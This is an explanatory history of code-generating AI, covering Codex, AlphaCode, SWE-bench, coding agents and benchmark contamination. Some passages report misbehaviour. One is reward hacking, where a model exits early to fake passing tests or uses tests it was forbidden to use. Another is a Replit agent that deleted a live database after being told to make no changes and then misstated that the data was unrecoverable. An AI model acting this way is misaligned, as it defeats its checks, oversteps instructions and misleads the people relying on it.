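# Code generation models from Codex to agentic coding, 2021 to 2025

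## How Codex, Copilot and AlphaCode wrote programs, 2021–2022

A code generation model is a language model that writes computer programs, usually from a description in ordinary English. Research on automatic programming goes back to the 1960s, but for most of that time it worked only for narrow special-purpose languages or very short snippets. In 2021 OpenAI trained some of its GPT language models further on public source code to create Codex, which could write working Python functions. GitHub, the code-hosting site that Microsoft owns, built a version of Codex into Copilot, an assistant for programmers. In early 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, followed with AlphaCode, which wrote solutions to programming-contest problems.

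By 2025 the successors of these systems worked through whole software projects, running commands and editing files. The systems of 2021 and 2022 did nothing of the kind. Each took in a prompt and wrote a program from top to bottom, with no chance to run it and repair it. (OpenAI has used the name Codex twice. The Codex of 2021 is a language model. The Codex agent of May 2025 shares only its name.)

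### Code as text to predict

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To generate text, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the result. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a paragraph or a program. In training, the model computes the same probabilities for text that people have already written. When it gives the actual next token a low probability, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers inside it) to raise that probability.

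Public code suits this method well because there is a lot of it and much of it includes explanations of what it does. Python programmers often begin a function with a docstring, a few lines of English that describe what the function does, followed by the code. A model that is good at predicting what follows a docstring can therefore write a function from a description. GPT-3, OpenAI's general text model of 2020, could already write some simple programs this way, although OpenAI had not trained it to do so. That encouraged Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) to try a specialised model, which they described in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*.

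OpenAI's researchers collected Codex's training data in May 2020 from 54 million public repositories (project folders) on GitHub, which held 179 GB of distinct Python files. They removed files that looked machine-written or had extremely long lines, which left 159 GB. They then fine-tuned GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters on this code, meaning that they continued training models that had already learned English. To their surprise, these models performed no better than models trained on code from scratch, though they reached that level faster. They guessed that the dataset was so large that starting from a trained model made no difference to the final result.

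### Why the score comes from running the program

Researchers had mostly graded generated code by its resemblance to a reference solution, often with BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts overlapping runs of words. This works badly for programs. Changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" barely alters the text but can make the program wrong, and a loop can do the same job as a one-line library call while sharing almost no text with it. When Chen and colleagues computed BLEU scores for Codex's output, the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily.

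Researchers evaluated generated functions by running them against unit tests, much as working programmers judge each other's code. A unit test is a small program that checks whether a piece of code gives the right result, for instance that a sorting function turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3. A function counted as correct if it passed all the unit tests for its problem.

HumanEval, the benchmark OpenAI built to evaluate Codex, has 164 problems, each with a function name and inputs, a docstring and tests, with an average of 7.7 tests per problem. OpenAI's researchers wrote the problems by hand because Codex had been trained on a large part of GitHub, which contains many solutions to published exercises. More than ten public repositories held answers to Codeforces contest problems used in an earlier benchmark. A model that has seen the answers in training may score well without being able to solve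 new problems, which researchers call contamination.

HumanEval problems are about as hard as easy programming interview questions. The largest Codex model had a 0.9 probability of passing in a single attempt when asked to return a list with every number increased by one. The probability was 0.17 for summing the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 for writing a function that undoes a simple scrambling of a string.

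Tests can also pass incorrect programs. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, read one solution to each of 50 HumanEval problems that one of their models had passed, and found that about 30% of the solutions were wrong. HumanEval scores from this period are therefore probably somewhat inflated. The problem was worse in older program-repair software, which passed thin test suites by deleting whatever functionality failed, a form of what people now call reward hacking.

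### What Codex could do, and how to count it

With one attempt per problem, the 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval, and GPT-3 solved 0%. GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model whose training text included some GitHub code, solved 11.4%. A Codex with only 300 million parameters solved 13.2%, so training on code evidently mattered more than size.

A language model picks its tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can give a different program each time. When Chen and colleagues drew 100 programs for each problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed the tests, Codex solved 70.2% of the problems.

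This measure is pass@k: the chance that at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests for a problem. The direct way to measure it is to generate k programs and look, but the result then jumps about from run to run. A steadier way is to generate a larger number n, count the c programs that pass, and ask what share of all possible groups of k would have contained a winner:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

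Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, so the fraction is the share of groups in which every program fails. With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 3, there are C(10, 3) = 120 groups of three, and C(8, 3) = 56 of them contain only failing programs. That gives 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

The formula above is unbiased because every group of k programs from the pool is itself a fair sample of k attempts. A simpler method takes the pass rate of two in ten as the chance of success and computes 1 − 0.8³, which is about 0.49. This method gives estimates that are too low on average, because it treats the three programs as if the same failure could be drawn from the pool more than once. OpenAI used n = 200.

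Pass@100 can't be calculated from the overall 28.8% because Codex's chance of success varies enormously between problems. If every problem had a 28.8% chance of being solved on each attempt, a hundred attempts would solve practically all of them. The unscrambling function, at 0.005 per attempt, has only about a 39% chance of being solved in a hundred attempts. Much of the increase from 28.8% with one attempt to 70.2% with a hundred comes from problems that Codex solved only occasionally.

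A user without tests cannot reach 70.2%, because someone still has to find the correct program among the hundred. Chen and colleagues looked for another way to choose, using Codex-S, a version of Codex they had trained further on correct standalone functions. Codex-S solved 37.7% of the problems in one attempt. When they generated 100 programs per problem and chose the one to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5%. Using the unit tests to choose instead raised the figure to 77.5%.

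Codex also failed in ways a human programmer would not. The team wrote 13 simple string operations, such as "convert the string to lowercase", and chained them together in docstrings. Each added operation cut the pass rate by a factor of two to three, whereas a person who can code two such steps in a row can code five. Codex also lost track of variables. When told to subtract 4 from both x and w, it subtracted it only from x. Codex was trained on hundreds of millions of lines of code, far more than any programmer reads in a career, but the team expected a strong student with one introductory course to solve more of the problems than Codex did.

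### The misalignment experiment

A model trained to match the text it continues should follow bad code with more bad code, even if it can write better code. Chen and colleagues tested whether Codex did this.

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" tested whether buggy code in a prompt affected the code that Codex wrote. Solutions with subtle bugs were written for 30 of the HumanEval problems. These were everyday mistakes, such as an off-by-one count or a single mistyped character, that let a program run but return a wrong answer. Codex models of various sizes were then tested on 158 HumanEval problems. Each problem was preceded by three worked examples with correct code, three with buggy code, or no examples. The examples never included the problem being tested. Some prompts also had a comment telling the model to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs.

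Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Adding an instruction to write correct code helped a little but did not close the gap. Codex also did significantly worse with no examples than with correct ones.

The team distinguished incompetence from misalignment. A model is incompetent if it fails at a task because it lacks the ability, and misaligned if it has the ability but does something else. Since "intent" is a doubtful notion for a language model, they also gave a measurable definition. A model is misaligned if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, provided that it can output A and can distinguish situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B.

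The experiment meets the first condition of that standard fairly well, because the same model wrote better programs for the same problems when the examples were good. The evidence for the second condition is weaker, because nobody tested whether Codex could tell the two situations apart. The team assumed that a little fine-tuning would teach it to recognise the instruction, which is probably true.

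The team also considered another explanation, that buggy examples may be so unlike the training data that the model is unable to write good code after them. They thought this unlikely to explain much, since GitHub has plenty of poor code and the bugs were of a common kind. The gap also grows with model size, which seems to fit their own account better. A larger model is better at identifying the kind of file it is completing, and in a file full of mistakes the most likely next function contains a mistake. If that is right, building larger models the same way will not fix the problem and may make it worse, as the team predicted.

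"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code", the Codex paper, listed several remedies for poor code, including labeling the training code by quality and then always asking the model for the high-quality kind. DeepMind did something very similar in AlphaCode a few months later.

### Copilot

GitHub and OpenAI launched Copilot in 2021, according to *9th Circuit Accepts Appeal In GitHub DMCA AI Case*, a report by the legal news service Mealey's. It is a paid subscription service that runs on a modified Codex and suggests code based on what the programmer has written. The first worry was whether the code was safe to use, and trials of Copilot's effect on programmers' speed came later.

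Chen and colleagues had run an early security test on the research models that Copilot's model descends from. They used five prompts that asked for encryption keys or encryption settings and generated about 30,000 programs. They marked a program as clearly insecure if it made an RSA key shorter than 2,048 bits or ran the AES cipher in ECB mode, which experts almost never recommend. A significant fraction failed, and programs that passed could still be unsafe in other ways. Larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones, over a tenfold range of sizes. The team took this as a hint that insecure code has the same source as the bugs in the previous experiment, because the training data contains a lot of it and the model reproduces what is common there.

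The other dispute was over ownership. Much public code carries a licence that requires anyone who copies it to keep the author's name and copyright notice. OpenAI cited a study in which fewer than 0.1% of suggestions matched the training code, and those were mostly stock phrases of the programming language. Some programmers nevertheless found their code in Copilot's output, nearly word for word and without the notice, and in November 2022 they sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 16 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their copyright-notice claim because it found that Copilot creates new works that never had a notice to remove (Miller, 2026, *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*). Two claims for breach of contract remain in the complaint.

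### AlphaCode

A HumanEval docstring more or less spells out what to write, but a contest problem requires the contestant to invent an algorithm that is both correct and fast enough. The problem statement runs to several paragraphs, often wrapped in an irrelevant story, and includes one or two example tests, each an input with its correct output. The contest server judges each submission on a much larger set of hidden tests and deducts points for wrong submissions. With one attempt per problem, Codex solved only 0.02% of the hardest tier of APPS, a benchmark with many such problems.

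Li and colleagues built AlphaCode around an observation that had surprised the Codex team, that a model solves more problems when it makes many attempts at each one. They took this approach close to its limit.

DeepMind pre-trained AlphaCode models of up to 41 billion parameters on 715 GB of GitHub code in twelve programming languages. Among smaller models, one pre-trained on all twelve languages later solved more contest problems than one pre-trained only on Python.

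DeepMind then fine-tuned the AlphaCode models on CodeContests, its own collection of 13,328 contest problems with correct and incorrect human submissions. To guard against contamination, every training example had appeared online before any of the problems held back for evaluation. DeepMind labeled the incorrect submissions as incorrect during training, and always included the label for a correct solution when prompting the model with a new problem. Together with a side task in which the model learned to predict correctness, this raised the share of problems that a 1-billion-parameter model solved from 6.8% to 10.6% when it generated a thousand programs per problem. At a million programs per problem, the gain shrank to less than a percentage point.

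AlphaCode generated up to a million programs for each new problem. To avoid near-copies, the team had it write half the programs in Python and half in C++. They also added randomly chosen difficulty ratings and topic tags, such as "greedy" or "dp" (dynamic programming), to the prompts, whether or not they fitted the problem.

The system then filtered the programs by running each one on the example tests from the problem statement and discarding the more than 99% that failed. For roughly one problem in ten, no program passed.

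The remaining 1% of a million programs was still ten thousand, and AlphaCode could submit at most ten. Many of the ten thousand were the same solution written differently. To group them, the team trained a second model to generate extra test inputs. The system ran all the remaining programs on these inputs and clustered those that gave identical outputs, which it could do without knowing the correct outputs. It then submitted one program from each cluster, from largest to smallest, up to ten. Li and colleagues suggest that this order works because correct programs all behave alike, so they form large clusters, while incorrect programs can fail in many different ways.

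The best AlphaCode system solved 34.2% of the problems in the CodeContests validation set when it generated a million programs per problem and submitted ten. The team had also used this set to tune the system's design. On the separate test set, it solved 29.6% with a hundred thousand programs per problem. The team also entered AlphaCode in simulated versions of ten Codeforces contests from December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants. It mostly solved the easier problems, and its average rank was in the top 54.3%, a little below the middle of the field. DeepMind estimated that its rating would put it in the top 28% of people who had entered a contest in the previous six months.

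Generating many programs and filtering them with example tests works because checking a program against an example is far easier than writing the program. A model that is right once in ten thousand tries is useless to someone who can look at only one, but example tests can reduce those tries to a short list with some computer time. Codex's results on the introductory problems in APPS show how much of the gain comes from selection. A single attempt solved 4.1% of them. When OpenAI generated a thousand programs per problem, dropped those that failed the three example tests and submitted one of the rest, it solved 22.8%. Submitting all thousand would have solved only 25.0%. This filtering isn't available in Copilot's setting, where a programmer has typed half a function and there are no tests yet.

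On harder problems, the example tests are a weaker guide to which programs are correct. Even with clustering, AlphaCode scored well below what it would have achieved by always choosing the best of its own programs. Further gains also required generating many more programs. On the validation set, going from a thousand programs per problem to a hundred thousand raised the best system's score from 21.0% to 31.8%, but the next tenfold increase, to a million, added only 2.4 points. Larger models gained more from every tenfold increase, and Li and colleagues concluded that improving the model was an effective way to avoid generating so many programs. AlphaCode 2, which Google DeepMind built on its Gemini model and announced in December 2023, solved 43% of the problems in a set of newer Codeforces contests. The company estimated that it placed ahead of 85% of entrants.

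## How coding agents came to edit whole projects, 2023–2025

Between 2023 and 2025, language models began to handle bug reports in large software projects, partly because the models got better and partly because developers gave them tools for searching a project, changing it and running the result. AlphaCode had made up to a million attempts at problems that fit on a page, but a working programmer more often starts with a bug report of a few paragraphs and a project of several hundred thousand lines, nearly all of them irrelevant to the bug.

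### GPT-4 and code that could run

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. It solved 67.0% of the problems in HumanEval, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5 and 28.8% for the Codex model of 2021. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also reports that GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 easy problems on LeetCode, a site of interview exercises, but only 3 of 45 hard ones, and that its rating on Codeforces was in the bottom 5% of contestants.

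OpenAI had also fine-tuned GPT-4 on people's ratings of its answers, which made it usable in conversation. A programmer could ask for a function, run it, paste the error message back and ask for a correction. On 23 March 2023 OpenAI automated part of that exchange with a plugin that gave ChatGPT a Python interpreter, so the model could run its own code in an isolated environment and read the result (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

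Letting models run their code and fix the errors helped less than one might expect. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023), Olausson, Inala and colleagues gave models their failed programs with the error messages, and asked them to explain the fault and fix it. Each repair uses another call to the model, so they compared the results with spending the same number of calls on fresh attempts. On a sample of APPS problems, ten first attempts by GPT-4 with one repair each did 5% better than twenty fresh attempts, but two first attempts with ten repairs each did 3% worse than fresh attempts alone. GPT-4's main weakness was in diagnosing the bugs. When human programmers explained them instead, the share of repairs that passed the tests rose from 33.3% to 52.6%.

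These were still self-contained puzzles. In a large codebase, the model also has to find the code that needs changing, and the whole project doesn't fit in its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). The larger version of GPT-4 could take in 32,768 tokens, or a few thousand lines of code. A model that must answer in one go has to work from whatever extract somebody chose for it, and can't open another file if that extract is the wrong one.

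### SWE-bench

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned this kind of work into a benchmark, *SWE-bench*. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They kept the accepted ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each change, and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass. That left 2,294 problems, 850 of them from the web framework Django.

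For each problem the model gets the text of the issue, 195 words on average, and the project as it stood before the fix. The average project has 438,000 lines of code. The model must produce a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add. It never sees the tests that decide the result, which come in two sets:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the human programmer's fix is in place. The typical problem has only one.
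- Pass-to-pass tests worked before the fix and must go on working. The typical problem has 51.

A patch counts only if it passes every test in both sets, so one that fixes the bug but breaks something else scores zero.

Anthropic's Claude 2, the highest-scoring model at launch, solved 1.96% of the problems. It had no tools, and a keyword search chose which files it saw. With a limit of 27,000 tokens of code, the search missed every relevant file in almost half the cases. Claude 2's score fell to 1.22% when the limit rose to 50,000 tokens. Only 43% of its patches were well-formed enough to apply to the code.

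Finding the right files was only part of the difficulty. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 only the files that the human fix had changed, it solved 4.8% of the issues. When they cut those files down to the changed lines and a little surrounding code, it solved 5.9%.

### One bug fix, step by step

A coding agent is a model in a loop. The model writes a short note about what to do next, followed by a command. The software around the model, called the scaffold, runs the command and adds its output to the text, and the model continues from there. The model still predicts the next token, as models did in 2021, but some of the text it works from is now command output.

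*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) includes the full record of one such run, in which GPT-4 Turbo worked on Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages. According to the issue, a program had passed the word GET to the library as bytes instead of text. The library converted the bytes into the characters b'GET', quotation marks included, and the server replied with a 404 error.

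The model first searched for sessions.py, the file named in the issue. It found two copies and opened the one outside the build folder, reasoning that the other was probably a by-product of packaging. Only the first 100 of the file's 671 lines were displayed, so the model searched the file for the conversion function and found the call on line 428. It replaced that line with four lines that check for bytes and decode them into text before the conversion. Then it wrote a short script that sent a request as the issue described. The request succeeded, and the model deleted the script and submitted its patch.

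The patch passed the hidden tests, but a maintainer would have written it slightly differently. The library already had a function for this conversion, and the human fix used it.

SWE-agent's prompt recommends reproducing the bug before editing the code. In this run, the model tested only after editing, but in 156 of the successful runs it began by writing and running a script to trigger the bug. Most runs also needed revision. From about the fifth step on, the most common pattern was to edit, run the code, read the error and edit again.

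### What the scaffold adds

SWE-agent solved 12.47% of SWE-bench with GPT-4 Turbo, while the same model had solved 1.31% from retrieved files. Most of that gain probably comes from having a loop at all. But Yang and colleagues also found that the design of the commands mattered a good deal. An ordinary Linux shell can print a 3,000-line file in one go, and it changes a file without showing the result. SWE-agent has a viewer that shows 100 lines at a time, and an editor that checks the syntax of each change, rejects broken ones and displays the new version. They removed or altered one feature at a time and ran the agent on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 simpler problems:

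| Scaffold, all with GPT-4 Turbo | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| SWE-agent as designed | 18.0% |
| Editor without the syntax check | 15.0% |
| No special editor | 10.3% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| No special search commands | 15.7% |
| Search shows one result at a time | 12.0% |
| Plain Linux shell only | 11.0% |

Three percentage points here equal nine problems, so the smaller gaps could be luck. Surprisingly, showing search results one at a time, as many editors built for people do, was worse than having no search tool, because the model tended to step through every match until it ran out of budget or context window.

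The syntax check deals with failed edits, which tend to be followed by more failed edits. About half of all runs included at least one rejected edit. A model starting an edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually getting it accepted, but after one rejection the chance fell to 57.2%. Successful runs finished early, typically in 12 steps, and Yang and colleagues suspected that a bigger budget would not have helped many of the other runs succeed.

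In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) concluded instead from such failures that the model shouldn't choose the steps. Their system follows a fixed sequence. The model gets a list of the project's files and picks suspicious ones, then narrows these down to classes and functions, and then to the places to edit. It writes several candidate patches, as well as tests meant to reproduce the bug. The system runs these tests and the project's existing ones to choose a patch. AlphaCode also generated candidates and filtered them, but in *Agentless* the model has to write some of the tests used for filtering.

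Agentless solved 32.0% of SWE-bench Lite, more than any open-source agent at the time, at an average cost of $0.70 per problem. It used GPT-4o, a newer model than the one in SWE-agent's trials, so the design doesn't account for the whole gap between SWE-agent's 18% and Agentless's 32%. OpenAI used Agentless to report the coding results of GPT-4o and its next model, o1. The drawback of a fixed sequence, as *PatchPilot* (2025) points out, is that Agentless cannot return to the first step and look for the bug elsewhere if every candidate patch fails its tests.

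Later models seem to need less help of either kind. SWE-bench now compares models in a simple loop with only a shell, much like the setup in the last row of the table.

### Devin

Devin, an agent from the start-up Cognition, prompted much of this work. Cognition's head, Wu (2024), presented it on 12 March 2024 in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*. Devin had a shell, a code editor and a web browser. Wu wrote that it could carry out engineering tasks that take thousands of decisions, and that it had completed real jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork.

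Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) says that Devin solved 79 of 570 problems, a random quarter of the benchmark. This gave it a score of 13.86%, against the earlier 1.96%. Devin had 45 minutes for each problem and no hints about which files to edit. Cognition removed each project's later history from Devin's copy so that it could not look up the real fix. Devin could still use the internet, so Cognition's staff checked the successful runs by hand to make sure it hadn't found the answers there.

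With 570 problems, a score like this varies by chance by about 1.5 percentage points in either direction. Devin's score was therefore far above that of Claude 2 used without tools, but not clearly above that of SWE-agent, which appeared within weeks and whose code was public.

By running tests and revising its code, Devin could fix mistakes that a system with one attempt would have submitted. In one successful case, it copied in a line of code suggested in an issue for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, although the line used a variable that did not exist yet. The tests failed, Devin read the error and corrected the line, and the tests passed.

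In April 2024 Carl Brown, a software engineer with a YouTube channel, went through Cognition's video of the Upwork demonstration and accused the company of lying about what it showed. The client had asked for instructions for setting up an existing program, but Devin wrote code instead. Some of the bugs it was shown fixing were in files that the client's project didn't contain, so Devin had apparently created those bugs itself. Brown did the job in 36 minutes, while Devin worked on it for six hours and failed, according to ITPro's *The world's first AI software engineer isn't living up to expectations*.

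Brown's criticism of the video does not undermine the benchmark result, because Cognition published Devin's patches for others to run. Devin went on general sale in December 2024 at $500 a month, but when the research company Answer.AI gave it 20 tasks, it completed only three. Anthropic's customer story about Cognition, *Working at the frontier* (2026), describes early 2024 as a time when "the basic mechanics of an agent barely held together".

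### Rewarding programs that pass

The largest improvement after 2024 came from training models with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for results rather than for matching text that people wrote. This works well for code because a computer can check the results by running tests.

In one widely used version, the model writes a group of attempts at the same problem. Each attempt gets a reward r, which is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. The training software then works out how much better or worse each attempt did than the rest of its group:

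advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two attempts out of eight pass. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. Training makes every token in the passing attempts somewhat more probable and every token in the failing ones less so. If all eight fail, none beats the average and the model learns nothing from that problem, so the useful problems are the ones it solves some of the time. AlphaCode picked out its rare good programs and submitted them, whereas this method also uses them to train the model to write similar programs on later problems.

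Training also reinforces whatever the model wrote before the program. If the model tends to succeed after working through an example or checking an earlier step, it learns to do that more often, even though nobody wrote such reasoning for it to copy. Models trained this way to write a long chain of thought before answering are called reasoning models. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the training method for its R1 model in January 2025. An experimental version, trained by reinforcement learning alone, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on a hard American school mathematics contest.

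Reinforcement learning was slower to improve models' work on whole software projects, because training needs a vast number of attempts and a large project's tests can take minutes to run. DeepSeek gave this as the reason R1 was not much better than its predecessor at software engineering. One solution was to train on only part of the task. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a simplified form of Agentless first finds the relevant files, and reinforcement learning trains the model only to write the patch. Another was to treat an agent's entire run as one attempt, so that a good search or a well-chosen test early on is also rewarded when the run ends in a fix.

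### Claude Code and the Codex agent

Anthropic released Claude Code as a preview in February 2025 and to everyone in May. It runs on the programmer's own machine in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. The model runs on Anthropic's servers, but its commands act on the programmer's local files. Claude Code can search and edit the project, run the tests, and commit changes to the project's history. By default it asks for permission before it edits a file or runs a command that could change something, so the user reviews the work as it happens. Users can approve a type of command in advance or turn off the permission requests altogether.

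OpenAI's Codex agent, also released in May 2025, ran each task in its own container on OpenAI's servers, with a copy of the project. At launch, the container had no internet access while the agent worked. A task took between one and thirty minutes, and a user could start several at once. The agent then presented its changes with the command logs and test results, and the user could ask for revisions or turn the changes into a pull request. The agent used codex-1, a version of the reasoning model o3 trained by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, including running tests repeatedly until they passed.

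The container limits the damage a mistake can do, but the reviewer does all the checking at the end, on a finished patch. Claude Code lets a person stop a bad idea at the second step, as long as they still read the requests instead of approving them out of habit.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were close behind. MiniMax M2.5 is within half a point of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in Steel.dev's score registry, *SWE-bench Verified*.

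### Where the method breaks

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns the reward, and the reward comes from the tests. If the tests for a sorting function use only two lists, a program that recognises those lists and returns stored answers earns as much reward as one that sorts. Earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task is called reward hacking. OpenAI researchers reported in March 2025 that a reasoning model they were training had learned a more general form of it, making the program exit early with the code that signals success, before all the tests had run.

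*Artificial or Just Artful?* (Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui, 2025) measured how including tests in the prompt affected five fairly small models' results on 148 hard programming tasks. Without the tests, the models solved between 15.5% and 24.4% of the tasks in one attempt. With all the tests, they solved between 37.2% and 54.7%. The higher range includes runs in which the prompt forbade the models to use the tests.

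That is good evidence that the instruction did not work, but weaker evidence of cheating, because tests also clarify vague requests. When Cognition showed Devin the hidden tests, it solved 23% of a sample of 100 problems, and one of the new successes was an issue whose test requires the exact wording of an error message. The experiment also involved no training, so it can't show how much of the habit comes from reward. Ben Sghaier and colleagues trace the habit to pre-training, which teaches a model to use any clue in its prompt.

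The failure that Chen and colleagues found in 2021 was not reward hacking. Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples because it was continuing the text in its prompt, with no score involved. Training on tests should reduce this problem, since a program with a copied bug usually fails and loses the reward. Better examples also help, and a good set of tests will catch the bugs that remain. A reward-hacked program has already passed the tests, so catching it requires tests that are harder to fool or a person who reads the code.

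Some failures occur without bad examples or a faulty score. In July 2025, an agent from the coding service Replit deleted the live database of investor Jason Lemkin's project after he had told it to make no further changes. It then wrongly told him that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised to separate the databases that agents work on from live ones.

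## What benchmark scores and trials with programmers show

AI companies have mostly measured their coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, where the best reported score rose from 33.2% in August 2024 to 97.0% in September 2026. Over the same two years, researchers found that many of the benchmark's problems were faulty and that models had seen some of the answers in training. Trials with working programmers gave more mixed results than the scores suggest.

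### The scores on SWE-bench Verified

Some problems in the original SWE-bench were nearly impossible because the hidden tests checked for details that the bug report never mentioned. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the problems, with three judging each one. OpenAI dropped a problem if any of the three saw a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of them, and picked 500 from the rest. GPT-4o solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of the new set. The new set has a larger share of easy problems, but scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, so the original probably contained many that no model could pass.

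| Date | Model | Scaffold | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Agentless | 33.2% |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic's simple setup | 62.3% |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic's custom scaffold | 70.2% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI's own | 74.9% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's own | 80.9% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's own | 93.9% |
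| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | mini-SWE-agent | 97.0% |

Claude Opus 4.5's score of 80.9% was a record when Anthropic announced it, according to Neowin's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.5*. Progress then seemed to stall, as Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% in February 2026. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* had not been sure that 93.9% was possible.

The table mixes scaffolds, so part of the rise comes from the scaffolds rather than the models. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, note that GPT-4o scored only 23% with SWE-agent. The testing company Vals AI offers a fairer comparison because it runs most models on SWE-bench Verified in one shell-only scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. In its tests, GPT-5 scored 69.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 76.4% and Claude Opus 5 97.0%. The first two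 scores are about five points lower than the developers reported, but scores still rise with newer models. Of the 42 problems expected to take a person one to four hours, the three models solved 26%, 40% and 90%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a similar overall score, 96.0% averaged over five trials. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because there is so little room left for improvement.

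Epoch AI also runs the benchmark itself, on 484 of the 500 problems. The other 16 don't run reliably on its machines, for instance because their tests need internet access. Leaving them out hardly changes the results. For example, GPT-5 Mini's score on another leaderboard would go from 59.9% to 59.8%.

Epoch AI's scaffold made a much bigger difference. In Epoch's early runs, DeepSeek's R1-0528 solved 33% of the problems, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with Agentless. Brand and Denain found that some models often failed to call the tools in Epoch's setup, which was based on SWE-agent, and that this ruined the run. In February 2026 Epoch upgraded the scaffold, test environments and token limits for its SWE-bench Verified runs, and scores rose significantly. Models now get a shell and two editing tools, one in Anthropic's format and one in OpenAI's. Familiar tools probably account for a good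 part of the gain, but Epoch made all the changes at once, so nobody can separate their effects. Epoch's scores from before and after the upgrade aren't comparable.

### Easy problems and faulty ones

The developers who screened the problems also estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer who knew the project. They estimated under 15 minutes for 39% of the problems, between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%, and more than four hours for only three problems. Some of these estimates may be too low. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had engineers do four of the problems estimated at under 15 minutes, and the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

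Django accounts for 231 of the 500 problems, according to a count published by the programmer Simon Willison. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, and 87% are bug fixes. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can fix small, clearly described bugs in well-known Python projects, but much weaker evidence that it can design a new feature or work in a company's private code.

Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed. They started with the 85 problems that none of the five leading systems had solved, checked 40 of them by hand and judged 14 invalid. At that rate, about 6% of the whole benchmark would be both unsolved and invalid. The 10% estimate assumes the same rate among problems that only one or two of the systems had solved.

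OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports worse problems. It audited 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the benchmark's 500. The true number could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362, but o3 solved those reliably, so their tests can't often be rejecting correct fixes.

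Part of the gap between the two estimates comes from which problems the reviewers examined. At the 35% rate that Brand and Denain found in their sample, 48 of OpenAI's 138 problems would be invalid, or just under 10% of the benchmark. The rest must come from how the reviewers judged the problems, or from differences between the samples.

In about 49 of the 82 faulty problems, the tests accept only one way of writing the fix. One problem is to improve how the code checker Pylint handles type hints. The tests import a function called get_annotation, which isn't in the problem description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In about 26 other problems, the tests cover things that the description leaves out. For example, a change to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three bugs, and its tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

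### Answers seen in training

If those 82 problems were truly impossible, no model could score above about 84% without somehow knowing what the tests required. Claude Opus 5's 97.0% leaves only 15 problems unsolved, so it must have solved at least 67 of the 82. Some of them may be hard rather than impossible. A model that has read the surrounding code can sometimes guess the name a maintainer would choose, but it can also reproduce an answer it has memorized.

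OpenAI found signs of this in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new Django parameter called edit_only, which the problem description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its chain of thought, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about each problem, over up to 15 turns, to elicit what they had memorized. Given a short piece of one bug report, GPT-5.2 named the right file and method and reproduced the key condition in the fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from another fix word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a problem description and its fix, down to the line numbers.

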